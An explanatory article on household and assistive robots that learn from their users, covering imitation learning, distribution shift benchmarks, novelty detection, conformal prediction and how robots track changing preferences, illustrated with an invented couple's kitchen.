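# Household robots that learn continually from the people they serve: distribution shift and changing preferences

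## Household robots and how they are trained

A household robot does physical chores in a private home, such as picking up and carrying things, wiping, folding, loading and putting away. The term best fits a machine with at least one arm and more than one job. Robot vacuum cleaners are far more common. Dreame Technology, a Chinese maker, shipped 1.5 million of them in a single quarter, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*. But a vacuum cleaner has one task, so its maker can settle most of its behaviour in advance, while a general chore robot has to cope with whatever is on the counter. Makers train chore robots before selling them, but the robots then work in kitchens that no engineer has seen, among people with their own habits. How they might keep learning from those people is an open research problem.

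An assistive robot physically helps people who have difficulty doing things unaided because of age, illness or disability. It might bring a spoon to the user's mouth, hold a cup steady or pick up a dropped phone. It differs from a household robot more in its users than in its hardware. A robot that fetches a glass of water saves one person a walk to the kitchen, but a person who cannot make that walk may depend on it to drink anything before her carer comes home.

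Research on care robots predates the current humanoids and covers various kinds of machines. A 2025 systematic review in *Geriatric Nursing*, as summarised in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, covered 41 studies of robots for emotional support, for communication and physical assistance, and for health management. The reviewers reported benefits for depression and quality of life, and concerns about usability and safety. These findings give some reason for optimism about care robots in general, but they cannot show that a humanoid now on sale could safely help someone out of a chair.

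In an invented household, Ruth has Parkinson's disease, which makes her hands shake and her movements slow and stiff, more so at some hours than at others. Her husband Sam is in good health. Their robot, which has two arms and moves on wheels, makes breakfast, including the tea, and tidies the kitchen. The same robot is a household robot for Sam, who finds it convenient, and an assistive robot for Ruth, who can no longer safely lift a full kettle.

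### Policies and vision-language-action models

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses, and what someone has asked for, into movements. Engineers write it as π(a | o, ℓ), the probability of the movement a given the observation o (camera images and joint angles) and the instruction ℓ. When Sam says "put the milk away", the policy receives his words, the current picture of the counter and the positions of both arms, and outputs a short stretch of movement, often about a second long. The cameras then supply a new picture, and the calculation repeats until the milk is in the fridge.

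Engineers once wrote such programs by hand, one task at a time. The usual design now is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its builders generally start with a network already trained on a very large collection of pictures and text, which therefore connects the word "saucepan" with the look of many different saucepans. They add an output for movements and train the network further on recordings of robots at work. Because the first stage covers so many objects, Ruth's robot may pick out an egg cup that appears in no robot recording. That stage teaches the network very little about force, because captions on the internet seldom mention things like how hard to hold an egg.

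1X, the American company with Norwegian roots that makes the NEO humanoid, uses a different design. It has built a world model, a network that generates video of how a scene could unfold. 1X claims in a press release that NEO can now produce and carry out actions across "countless scenarios", but this is only the company's description of its own product. General language models have also begun to control robots directly. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, OpenAI's Astra can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm, given only the arm and a video feed, although OpenAI did not design it for physical work.

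### Demonstrations and remote operation

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, which the robot learns to imitate. The person may move the robot through it or may do it without the robot. To teach porridge, someone could guide the robot's arms through measuring the oats, pouring the milk and stirring, while the machine records every camera image and joint angle along the way. Training then adjusts the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the recorded movements become more probable in the recorded situations. In its simplest form the training minimises

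L = −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ),

where the sum runs over every moment t of every demonstration. L is small when the policy gives high probability to what the person actually did.

That formula doesn't measure how the porridge turns out. If the demonstrator always let the pan boil over, a policy that did the same would score perfectly. The formula also doesn't measure how the policy acts in situations missing from the recordings.

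Recordings of robots doing household tasks are scarce because, unlike web pages, they haven't been accumulating for twenty years. "We have a big lack of data," William Shi, who runs the European business of the Shanghai maker AgiBot, told Hindustan Times. AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, collects data without robots. It pays people to wear sensors through their working day and sends sensor-wearing cleaners to private homes. The first three hours of cleaning are free, and later visits start at $10 an hour. This pricing suggests that a home is worth less to the company once it has been recorded.

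In remote operation, a person somewhere else controls the robot's body, usually with a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras. An operator in another city might load Ruth and Sam's dishwasher this way on a Tuesday evening. The dishes get done, and the session leaves behind a demonstration in exactly the kitchen where the robot has to work. 1X's operators wear headsets and touch-sensitive gloves for this purpose, according to Sacra's *1X Technologies*, an investor profile, and the company uses the recordings to train its models further. (Remote operators are teachers of a particular kind, with a good view of the task and a poor one of the household.)

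### Fine-tuning and reward models

Most makers fine-tune an existing model for each chore rather than train a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. A model that can already grasp cups and open cupboards might learn to make porridge from a few hundred recordings of the task.

ROBOTERA (2026), a Beijing company that makes robot hands, described how people prepared food with real utensils while wearing an exoskeleton, a frame around the hand that recorded their finger movements and fingertip force. NVIDIA's general robot model, GR00T 2, was then trained further on those recordings, with no remote operation for these tasks, and controlled a two-armed robot with hands of matching shape. The robot succeeded in 60% of attempts at preparing banana yogurt and 80% at scooping granola. These are the vendor's own figures, and ROBOTERA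 did not report the number of attempts. If the two successes are independent, the robot would prepare both correctly on 48% of mornings (0.6 × 0.8). That is a good result for a laboratory, but Ruth would miss some part of her breakfast about every other day.

Imitation alone gives the robot no measure of how well it did, and for that some developers add a reward model: a learned function that scores how good a behaviour is, used in place of a person's judgement. A common way to build one starts with pairs of recordings. Sam watches two clips of the robot loading the dishwasher, one with the bowls facing down and one with a bowl facing up and full of dirty water, and picks the first. From many such choices a network learns to give each clip a number r, such that

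P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two clips have equal scores, a person is equally likely to choose either. If one scores 2 points higher, the chance that a person would choose it is about 88%. The reward model can score thousands of attempts that Sam will never watch, and developers use the scores to throw out bad demonstrations or to train the policy by trial and error towards behaviour that scores higher. The policy improves only as measured by these scores. If Sam never compared clips in which the robot put a sharp knife point-up in the cutlery basket, the reward model's score for that behaviour is a guess.

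### Who has such a robot at the end of 2026

Makers now ship thousands of humanoid robots, but few go to homes. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026). Research and education, shows and exhibitions, and government data-collection centres took 69% of them. Some of the rest do reach private buyers. The Chinese company PrimeBOT began delivering personal robots in seven cities on 1 October, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and had built 10,000 by early November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. However, the robots seem to be marketed for companionship and general assistance rather than cooking or cleaning.

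NEO is the best-known robot offered to consumers for chores. It is about 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. Its maker, 1X, opened pre-orders on 28 October 2025. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), offered it for $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month with delivery at an unspecified later date. 1X planned to start mainly in the United States and expand to other markets from 2027. The monthly plan has a six-month minimum (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*), so the least a customer can spend is about $3,000.

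Interest in NEO was high. In *NEO Factory* (2026), posted on 30 April, 1X reported 10,000 pre-orders in five days. A pre-order is a weaker commitment than a purchase, since the order page that Market Business News described in October asks for a refundable $200 deposit. In the same post, 1X told customers that some would get a NEO that year and others later, and that the first units off the line were going to its own staff for testing at home. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming" and described employees who had wired a spare NEO head, without a body, into their home electronics. No delivery to a paying customer seems to have become public by early December.

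If Ruth and Sam's NEO came tomorrow, it could open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights, which Jang and colleagues list as functions that work from the first day. But as Notebookcheck pointed out, 1X had still not specified this spring which functions would work without human help at launch. NEO would not make their breakfast, because cooking is off limits at first, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the product. 1X aims to help older and disabled people later, and eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that the company is still refining those uses.

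For chores that the robot cannot yet do, the owner books a "1X Expert". According to SMARTmania, this is a 1X employee in the United States who can connect only at a time the owner sets, and only once the owner admits them by voice or phone. Light rings where the robot's ears would be change colour while a person is in control. The company promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter, though it then cannot clean those rooms. Owners can also steer the robot themselves with a phone app and a headset, so Sam could be his own remote expert. In an early press trial, NEO needed more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person controlled all of those movements, so the trial does not measure the policy's performance, but it does show how slow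 and awkward the demonstrations used to train the policy may be.

The Chinese counterpart is the SeeLight S1, a two-armed robot on wheels that the company GigaAI unveiled in Wuhan on 20 May 2026. Reports conflict on when household trials start. On 7 June, Shen and Du (2026) wrote in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that the first 100 units "have entered household testing". A day later, China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported that a Wuhan firm, evidently the same one, still planned to send 100 robots to ordinary households, free of charge, from the third quarter. Antena 3's *Roboții umanoizi care fac ouă ochiuri, spală rufe și fac curat*, a Romanian report that relays the *South China Morning Post*, may explain part of the discrepancy. It says 100 robots would go first to housing for technology workers in May,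 and Wuhan families would receive theirs only in the first half of 2027. On the most cautious reading, some robots were in company-arranged housing by June and ordinary families were still waiting. It is unclear whether the trial planned for the third quarter began on time.

The S1 is closer than NEO to what Ruth and Sam need. In the demonstration that Shen and Du describe, it answered a spoken request for breakfast by fetching bread, heating fried chicken in a microwave and serving the meal in under eight minutes. The demonstration took place in a model apartment, which the company could arrange as it liked. The best recent number for unfamiliar homes comes from the American maker Figure, which reports that its humanoids completed 56% of their trials in 30 such homes.

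Tau Robotics already cleans homes in San Francisco, by invitation, with eight humanoid robots. *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco*, a TecnoAndroid article from this autumn, reports that the robots had worked about 160 hours over nearly 100 visits. Human operators guide them in real time with some help from software. TecnoAndroid reports that the service is free, whereas Hindustan Times gives a price of $60 an hour. The robots' cameras stay on throughout each visit, and the company keeps the recordings indefinitely and trains its models on them.

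Assistive robots that can handle objects have reached a handful of disabled people's homes, mostly as research projects. The best-known user is probably Henry Evans, a Californian whose stroke left him unable to speak or move his arms and legs. Since the early 2010s he has worked with university and company researchers on robots that he steers with small head movements to scratch an itch, shave his face, or do similar tasks. These robots relied much more on his steering than on a learned policy, so he could correct a bad movement as it happened.

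## Distribution shift: why a trained robot meets situations it was not trained for

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a robot's training and those it meets in use. The word "distribution" has its statistical sense here. Every moment of a demonstration contains an instruction ℓ, an observation o, the right movement a and the observation o′ that comes next, and one can treat these moments as draws from a probability distribution. Ruth and Sam's kitchen has a distribution of its own. The two always differ a little, since no two mornings give the cameras identical pictures, and most small differences do no harm. The distribution splits into four factors, each of which can change:

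p(ℓ, o, a, o′) = p(ℓ) · p(o | ℓ) · p(a | o, ℓ) · p(o′ | o, a).

If p(o | ℓ) changes, the robot gets new inputs. Its developers recorded porridge-making under the even ceiling lights of a studio. Ruth and Sam's kitchen faces east, and at breakfast in December the low sun covers half the pan in glare. The right movements are the same as in the studio, but the robot has to find the pan despite the glare.

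New dynamics are a change in p(o′ | o, a), the result of a movement. After a year the rubber pads on the gripper have worn smooth, and a squeeze that used to hold a mug now lets it slide. A cast-iron pan causes similar trouble if it looks like the old aluminium one and weighs three times as much. (The right movement then changes too, because a heavy pan needs a firmer grip, and the cameras cannot show the weight.)

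When Sam asks the robot to descale the kettle, a task that no recording covers, the distribution of instructions p(ℓ) has changed. A plain VLA will still move the robot's arms, because it can only output movements.

Sometimes the right action changes although the scene and the request stay the same. Until last week, Sam's request to "put the bottle out" meant the blue bin. The council now collects glass in the green one, so p(a | o, ℓ) has changed. A change in what Ruth wants is also this kind of shift.

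The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) traces distribution shift after a robot's sale to the environment, the user and the robot's body, which can change through wear or sensor drift, for example. Another survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), points out that outdated evidence can become useful again. For example, if Sam's sister stays for a week and rearranges the cupboards, the robot's record of where the plates are is wrong until she leaves and Sam puts them back.

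### How small errors compound

A robot's own errors can also put it in unfamiliar situations, even in the studio where its developers made the recordings. Suppose it moves the spoon a centimetre too far to the left and misses the pan. The demonstrators rarely made that mistake, so the recordings contain few examples of a spoon in that position or of how to bring it back. The robot's next movement is therefore more likely to be wrong, and may take the spoon still further from anything in the recordings.

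Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in an early 2010 paper, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the rate at which the policy departs from the expert's choice, measured in situations that the expert reached. Let J be the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). For plain imitation,

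J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

At one movement a second, a robot making porridge takes 100 steps in less than two minutes. With an error rate of 0.01, T²ε is then 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The total loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee does not rule out any outcome.

A policy can be right 99% of the time and still fail completely, because ε is an average over the steps. If a policy always gets the first of 100 movements wrong but would get the other 99 right, its error rate is 0.01. But if that first movement knocks over the milk, and no demonstration includes spilt milk, every later step can be wrong too.

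Errors that are spread evenly do less damage, though still a lot. If the policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, its chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it makes about 37 wrong movements on average, compared with the one that the training error rate alone would suggest. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which a second mistake can undo the first. Their formula for it gives about 29 mistakes at the same error rate and length.

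The bound improves if the error rate is low in the situations that the policy itself reaches. In that case,

J(robot) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

The new quantity u is the most that a single wrong movement can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct any mistake at once, u is 1 and the extra cost is at most 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If recovery takes five steps, the extra cost is at most 5. But some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone even by an expert. For these, u can approach T, and the bound rises back towards 100. Linear growth therefore depends on the chore as well as the training, and many kitchen chores allow mistakes that can't be undone.

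### The DAgger algorithm

To get a low error rate in the situations that the robot itself reaches, the training data must contain them. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the data in rounds:

1. An expert makes porridge several times, and the developers train a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy makes porridge, mistakes included, while the robot records every situation it gets into.
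3. The expert goes through those situations and gives the movement she would have made in each.
4. The developers add the new pairs of situation and movement to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In step 2, the developers can let the expert steer for a share β of the time and reduce that share each round. This keeps the bad early policies from filling the collected data with situations that a better policy would never get into. However, Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, where the expert steers only in the first round, often works best.

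They proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on everything collected over the rounds. This error rate could well be higher than the original 0.01, because the collection now includes spoons in odd places. The proof assumes unlimited recordings in each round. With a fixed number per round, the number of rounds the proof requires grows with T squared.

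DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a car-racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program served as the expert and could label any situation with almost no effort. Labeling is harder in a kitchen, because hardly anyone can look at a picture of a tilting pan and write down the right angles for seven joints. Someone also has to let a half-trained policy control the robot near a hot stove. A common compromise is for a person to take over when things go wrong, which gives the developers a recording of the recovery but not a label for every situation.

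### How far current models fall

Much of the published evidence on shift comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove or a bottle in a basket. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) now regularly succeed in more than 90% of attempts. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks, with objects moved by amounts too small to see.

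In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the same tasks in seven ways to produce 10,030 variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), each kind of change has between 1,076 and 1,601 variants, and the official rules allow training only on the unaltered demonstrations. The success rates below, in per cent, come from a comparison in *ΔWAM* (2026) and are for π0 and its successor π0.5, two VLAs from the American company Physical Intelligence.

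| What changed | π0 | π0, rerun | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 91.3 | 96.9 |
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 61.0 | 75.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 40.8 | 77.5 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 63.5 | 85.6 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 89.3 | 96.9 |
| Background | 81.4 | 84.1 | 94.6 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 80.1 | 89.7 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 76.4 | 85.7 |

The newer model handles altered tasks much better, succeeding in 85.7% of them, compared with 53.6% for π0. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar 84.6% for the newer model. All such figures are uncertain, though, because results for the same model can vary widely between runs. The two columns for π0 show success rates of 13.8% and 61.0% with a moved camera, perhaps because of differences in fine-tuning.

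Moving the camera or changing the robot's starting pose reduces the performance of π0 and π0.5 the most. Some of the camera changes are large, up to double the original distance from the scene. A household robot carries its cameras on its body, so for Ruth and Sam's robot the nearest equivalent is standing somewhere else at the counter. A wrist camera helps. When Fei and colleagues moved the scene camera, OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA, succeeded in 59.7% of attempts with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one.

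π0.5's sturdiness doesn't carry over to every test. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus alters two-armed simulated tasks in the same seven ways. There, *ΔWAM* reports, π0.5 drops from 78.4% to 49.6% in altered light and to 27.6% when the arms start in a different pose. No model in that comparison gets above 46% with a moved camera.

The figures for reworded instructions should be read with caution, because a model that ignores the instruction will also cope well with a rewording of it. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate hardly changed on one of the four LIBERO task sets. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original action.

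Zhou and colleagues found much the same with OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. In their examples, the arm reached for the salad dressing when the instruction was "xxx", and closed its gripper on air after they removed the bottle. When they moved objects to new positions, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one task set. Success fell further in these tests than in the layout row of the table. One likely reason is that LIBERO-Plus counts added clutter as a layout change, and clutter has little effect on several models. Moving the object that the robot has to pick up lowers their success rates far more.

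Robots often fail at chores even without distribution shift, which adds to those failures. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of NVIDIA's robot model, in simulated kitchens. The model first tried 16 chores with nothing altered, and it met the study's bar of 12 successes in 20 attempts on only four of them. It loaded the dishwasher in 9 of 20 attempts and never managed to get toasted bread.

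For the four chores that passed (soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls and washing lettuce), Wang and colleagues ran each episode once unaltered and once with each of twelve alterations, for a total of 1,040 runs. They kept everything else the same, including the policy's random numbers. The model succeeded in 73.8% of unaltered runs. With strong blur it never succeeded, and every run that blur caused to fail ended before the first subgoal. When the robot started from a different spot, typically about 10 centimetres and 10 degrees off, the success rate fell by 26 points. A robot on wheels will often stop that far from its mark. Cutting the light to 40% lowered the success rate by only 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

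The average changed little, but many individual episodes had a different outcome. In the dimmest light, 10 of 80 episodes went from success to failure and 8 went from failure to success. For Sam, this means that a robot with a steady success rate may fail to make the same breakfast it made yesterday because a cloud has dimmed the kitchen. The experiment tested one model in simulation, so the exact figures may not hold in a real kitchen.

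Tests on real robots are smaller. For *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a cheap arm in a light box and collected 500 demonstrations of ten tasks. They used these to fine-tune four pretrained VLAs and to train three other policies from scratch, then ran each task five times. On the eight tasks that also had an altered version, π0.5's success rate fell from 55% to 35% with the alterations. Huang and colleagues say three of the four VLAs, including π0.5, did about as well with new colours and shapes, although π0.5's successes fell from 17 in 25 runs to 12. π0.5 did worse when the number of repetitions changed. The demonstrations showed the arm lifting a bowl once or three times, and π0.5 failed all five runs when told to lift it a different number of times. A robot trained only on recordings of one and three spoonfuls of sugar may likewise get it wrong when Ruth asks for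 two.

Lighting can also matter more in reality than the simulations suggest. In one of *ΔWAM*'s real-robot tests, π0.5 had to move ingredients. Its progress score, where 1 is a finished task, was 0.73 in normal conditions and 0.10 under green light or with a new tabletop. However, each score is an average of only three trials, and green light is rare in kitchens.

Training on more varied data helps with some changes more than others. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied recordings, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. The extra recordings covered the same kinds of change as the test, so they prepared the model for shifts the researchers had already thought of. The researchers also found that two changes at once do more harm than their separate effects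 would predict. When a robot enters a new home, as in Figure's trials in 30 new homes, nearly everything changes at once.

### How a robot can notice shift

No training set covers every kitchen, so a robot should ideally detect situations its training did not prepare it for. A novelty detector is a program that measures how different a situation is from the training data. A simple one uses an inner layer of the policy's network to turn each camera picture into a list of numbers, then computes the distance from that list to the closest list from a training picture. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the robot stops or calls someone. Another kind uses several copies of the policy, trained from different random starting points, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

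The threshold is hard to set. If it accepts 95% of ordinary pictures, a job of 100 steps will produce about five false alarms. A looser threshold would interrupt Sam less often but miss more real problems.

KnowNo, a method that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures a robot's uncertainty about what to do next. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot then uses conformal prediction, a statistical procedure, to turn these probabilities into a set of steps with a known chance of containing the right one. If the set contains only one step, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks for help.

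The procedure needs calibration cases, which are situations where someone has supplied the right answer. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the right answer, so a high score means a bad guess. With 99 cases, the 90th smallest score is the cutoff for a set of options that should include the right answer 90% of the time. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.25. Suppose Sam says "bring Ruth her cup", and the model gives 0.48 to the mug with a lid, 0.41 to the china teacup and 0.06 to the measuring cup. The mug and the teacup are both in the set, so the robot asks Sam which one he means.

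The 90% guarantee assumes that today's situation comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Today's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, in which case the set contains the right option. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the language model is worse at guessing in Ruth and Sam's kitchen than in the calibration cases, today's score will tend to be among the highest. The set might then contain the right option only 60% of the time, and the robot would have no way to tell. New calibration cases from this kitchen would restore the guarantee, but someone would have to supply the right answer for all 99.

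Even with valid calibration, the guarantee holds only on average over many situations, and it covers only the choice of step. A robot can choose the right mug with full confidence and still drop it because its gripper pads are worn.

In late December, Sam hangs tinsel along the kitchen shelf and spreads a red cloth on the table. The kettle and mugs are in their usual places, so the robot should move as before, but the camera images are unlike anything in the training data and the novelty detector raises alarms all morning. Most of these alarms are probably needless, since changed backgrounds lowered π0.5's score on LIBERO-Plus by only about two points. Sam may well turn the detector off after a few days. KnowNo would likely do better, since tinsel has little bearing on which mug Ruth uses. Strictly speaking, though, KnowNo's guarantee no longer applies, because its calibration cases contained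 no tinsel.

The case of the bottle and the bins is harder to detect, because the scene is familiar but the usual action is wrong. The image and the request both closely match the training data, so the novelty detector doesn't flag them. Several copies of the policy would all choose the blue bin because they were trained on the same recordings. KnowNo's language model might assign the blue bin a probability of 0.95, which would leave only one option in the prediction set, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

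Sensors can catch some mistakes in familiar scenes. A gripper that closes on air registers no resistance, and a camera can check whether the robot is holding the tomato sauce that Sam asked for. But sensors can't detect that a bottle is in the wrong bin, even after the robot has put it there, because the blue bin was correct last week. The correction has to come from a source that reflects the new rule, for example the council's leaflet, or Sam when he opens the bin.

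## Preferences that change, and how a robot can tell

The council prints its new rule about glass on a leaflet. What Ruth wants with her breakfast can change just as suddenly with no printed notice, while the kitchen and the request stay the same.

A preference is a ranking, either of outcomes (tea over coffee) or of ways of doing a task (setting the cup down on Ruth's left rather than her right). The score r in a reward model expresses such a ranking numerically. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser scheme, in which a person can want an option, reject it or be indifferent to it. The robot needs to record rejections separately, because knowing that Ruth likes tea best doesn't tell it whether she would accept coffee. Unlike an instruction, which picks one option on one occasion, a preference also applies when the person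 says nothing. A preference change is a lasting change in the ranking.

The simplest way for a robot to learn of a change is for the person to enter it in a settings menu. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) call this customisation in *Responsible Personalisation*. They note that it keeps the user in control but disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill to do it. The settings also stay the same until somebody changes them, and Ruth's tremor would make the touchscreen hard for her to use. The robot could instead work out what she wants from what she says and does, but this is difficult.

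### Why Ruth stopped taking her tea

The robot has brought Ruth tea in a china cup every morning for a year. In March her tremor gets worse, and one morning she leaves the tea untouched, for which there are at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | What Ruth would want tomorrow | What the robot should store |
|---|---|---|
| She has gone off tea | Coffee | Coffee, in place of tea |
| She likes tea on steady mornings and cold juice on shaky ones | Depends on her hands | Both drinks, with the condition |
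| She is seeing the dentist and wants only water today | Tea | Nothing |
| The robot guessed wrong a year ago, and she has been drinking tea out of politeness | Coffee | Coffee, and a note that tea was a guess |
| She still likes tea best but can't lift a full cup without spilling | Tea in something she can hold | Tea as before, with a different cup |
| Sam sent it back because he worries about scalds | Tea | Sam's objection, under Sam's name |

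A lasting change in preference is easy to confuse with a preference that depends on context, because on any one day both look like a request for a different drink. If the robot replaces tea with juice after one shaky morning, it will be wrong on the next steady one. It can tell the two apart only by observing more mornings or hearing an explanation from Ruth.

The robot should make the same new entry whether its first guess was wrong or the preference really changed, but a wrong guess should also lower its confidence in its other notes. If it guessed that Ruth drinks tea because many people her age do, it may have guessed her bedtime and her taste in radio the same way.

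If Ruth can no longer manage the cup, her ranking hasn't changed. When the robot hands her a full china cup, she now spills hot tea in her lap instead of drinking it. This distribution shift is a change in p(o′ | o, a), meaning that the same movement now has a different result, and the remedy is a different movement or a different cup. If the robot instead records "Ruth dislikes tea", it takes away a drink she enjoys and hides a worsening tremor that her doctor would probably want to hear about. The two kinds of change can overlap, since after a few scalds she may come to prefer something cold.

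The robot can test for this by changing one thing at a time. If it brings tea in the mug with the lid, half full, and Ruth drinks it, the trouble was the cup. If she doesn't drink that either, she has more likely stopped liking tea. The robot could also ask her, "Is it the tea or the cup?"

### When Ruth and Sam disagree

The robot first has to know whose wish it is hearing. When Sam says "no tea for Ruth", he may be passing on what she told him or giving his own opinion. Suppose the robot can tell which, and it learns that Ruth wants her china cup but Sam wants her to use the mug with the lid.

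Civit and colleagues sort conflicts into three types. One person may want an option that another rejects, two people may want different options, or they may reject different ones. (If Sam wanted the mug and Ruth didn't mind, there would be no conflict.) To settle a conflict, their system weighs arguments. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 and can support or attack an option or another argument. An option's final strength σ depends on its own base score τ and on E, the summed strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers:

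σ = τ + (1 − τ) · E² / (1 + E²) if E > 0,

σ = τ − τ · E² / (1 + E²) if E ≤ 0.

The robot chooses the strongest option. For fairness, all options start with the same base score, here 0.5. Suppose Ruth argues that she has drunk from this cup for thirty years, and Sam argues that she could scald herself. Ruth's argument scores 0.8, and it supports the cup and attacks the mug. Sam's scores 0.6, and it supports the mug and attacks the cup. For the cup, E is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which gives it a strength of 0.52 against 0.48 for the mug, so the robot chooses the cup. The robot's own observations also count as arguments. If it has seen two spills this week, and that argument supports the mug and attacks the cup with a score of 0.7, the cup drops to 0.40 and the mug rises to 0.60.

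This method lets Ruth see exactly which argument went against her, but the outcome depends on scores that somebody has to choose. If the spills scored 0.2 instead of 0.7, both options would end at 0.50, and the system would need a further rule, such as choosing the more efficient option or asking the two of them for more arguments. Civit and colleagues also prove that, except at extreme values, each new argument for an option increases its lead over the others. A person who offers five reasons therefore has an advantage over one who just says no. The formula also doesn't give Ruth a greater say, even though the tea and the hands are hers.

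Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that tests older people for frailty when a caregiver and the person being tested want different things. One of the arguments is that the person doesn't feel safe repeating a test. The example shows how the calculation works but leaves open whose wishes should prevail when only one of them bears the risk.

### PAHF: questions before acting, corrections afterwards

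A robot that learns from one person at a time has to keep up with her preferences as they change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for this called PAHF, developed at Meta with researchers from Princeton and Duke. PAHF applies to software agents as well as robots.

In each round t (for Ruth, each breakfast), the person has a preference state Mₜ that the robot cannot observe. The robot keeps an estimate, M̂ₜ, in a preference memory made of short written notes. Given an instruction ℓₜ and an observation oₜ, it chooses an action aₜ with a policy π(aₜ | ℓₜ, oₜ, M̂ₜ). The loss for a round is 1 if aₜ differs from the best action under Mₜ and 0 otherwise, and the robot aims to keep its total loss low. This loss ignores how serious a mistake is, so serving Ruth lukewarm tea counts the same as serving her a drink she is allergic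 to.

The notes can be incomplete, in which case the robot can tell that it doesn't know something. They can also be out of date. If M̂ₜ contains "tea" after Ruth has switched to coffee, the robot is confident and wrong, as it was about the blue bin, and sees no reason to ask. PAHF deals with the two faults at different points in a loop:

1. The robot looks up the notes that bear on the request. If they don't settle the choice, it asks a question and stores the answer before it acts.
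2. It acts on the instruction, the scene, the notes and any answer.
3. If the result is wrong, the person says so, and the robot revises its notes.

For each revision, a language model first checks whether the remark contains anything personal ("thank you", for example, does not). If so, the model condenses the remark to a short note and looks for the most similar note in memory. If the similarity passes a threshold, the model writes a merged note that replaces the old one. Otherwise it adds a new note.

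A separate prompt distinguishes a changed preference from a conditional one by the user's wording. "Changed my mind about" counts as a change, and "I like X when tired" counts as an addition. In an example from Liang and colleagues, Kate asks for Coke on the first day. On the second, she is sleepy, gets Coke again and explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third, she is sleepy and gets tea, but now wants coffee. The robot can follow this because Kate explains her preferences so clearly. If Ruth says "I can't manage tea any more", the wording suggests a changed preference, and the robot could well delete tea from its notes.

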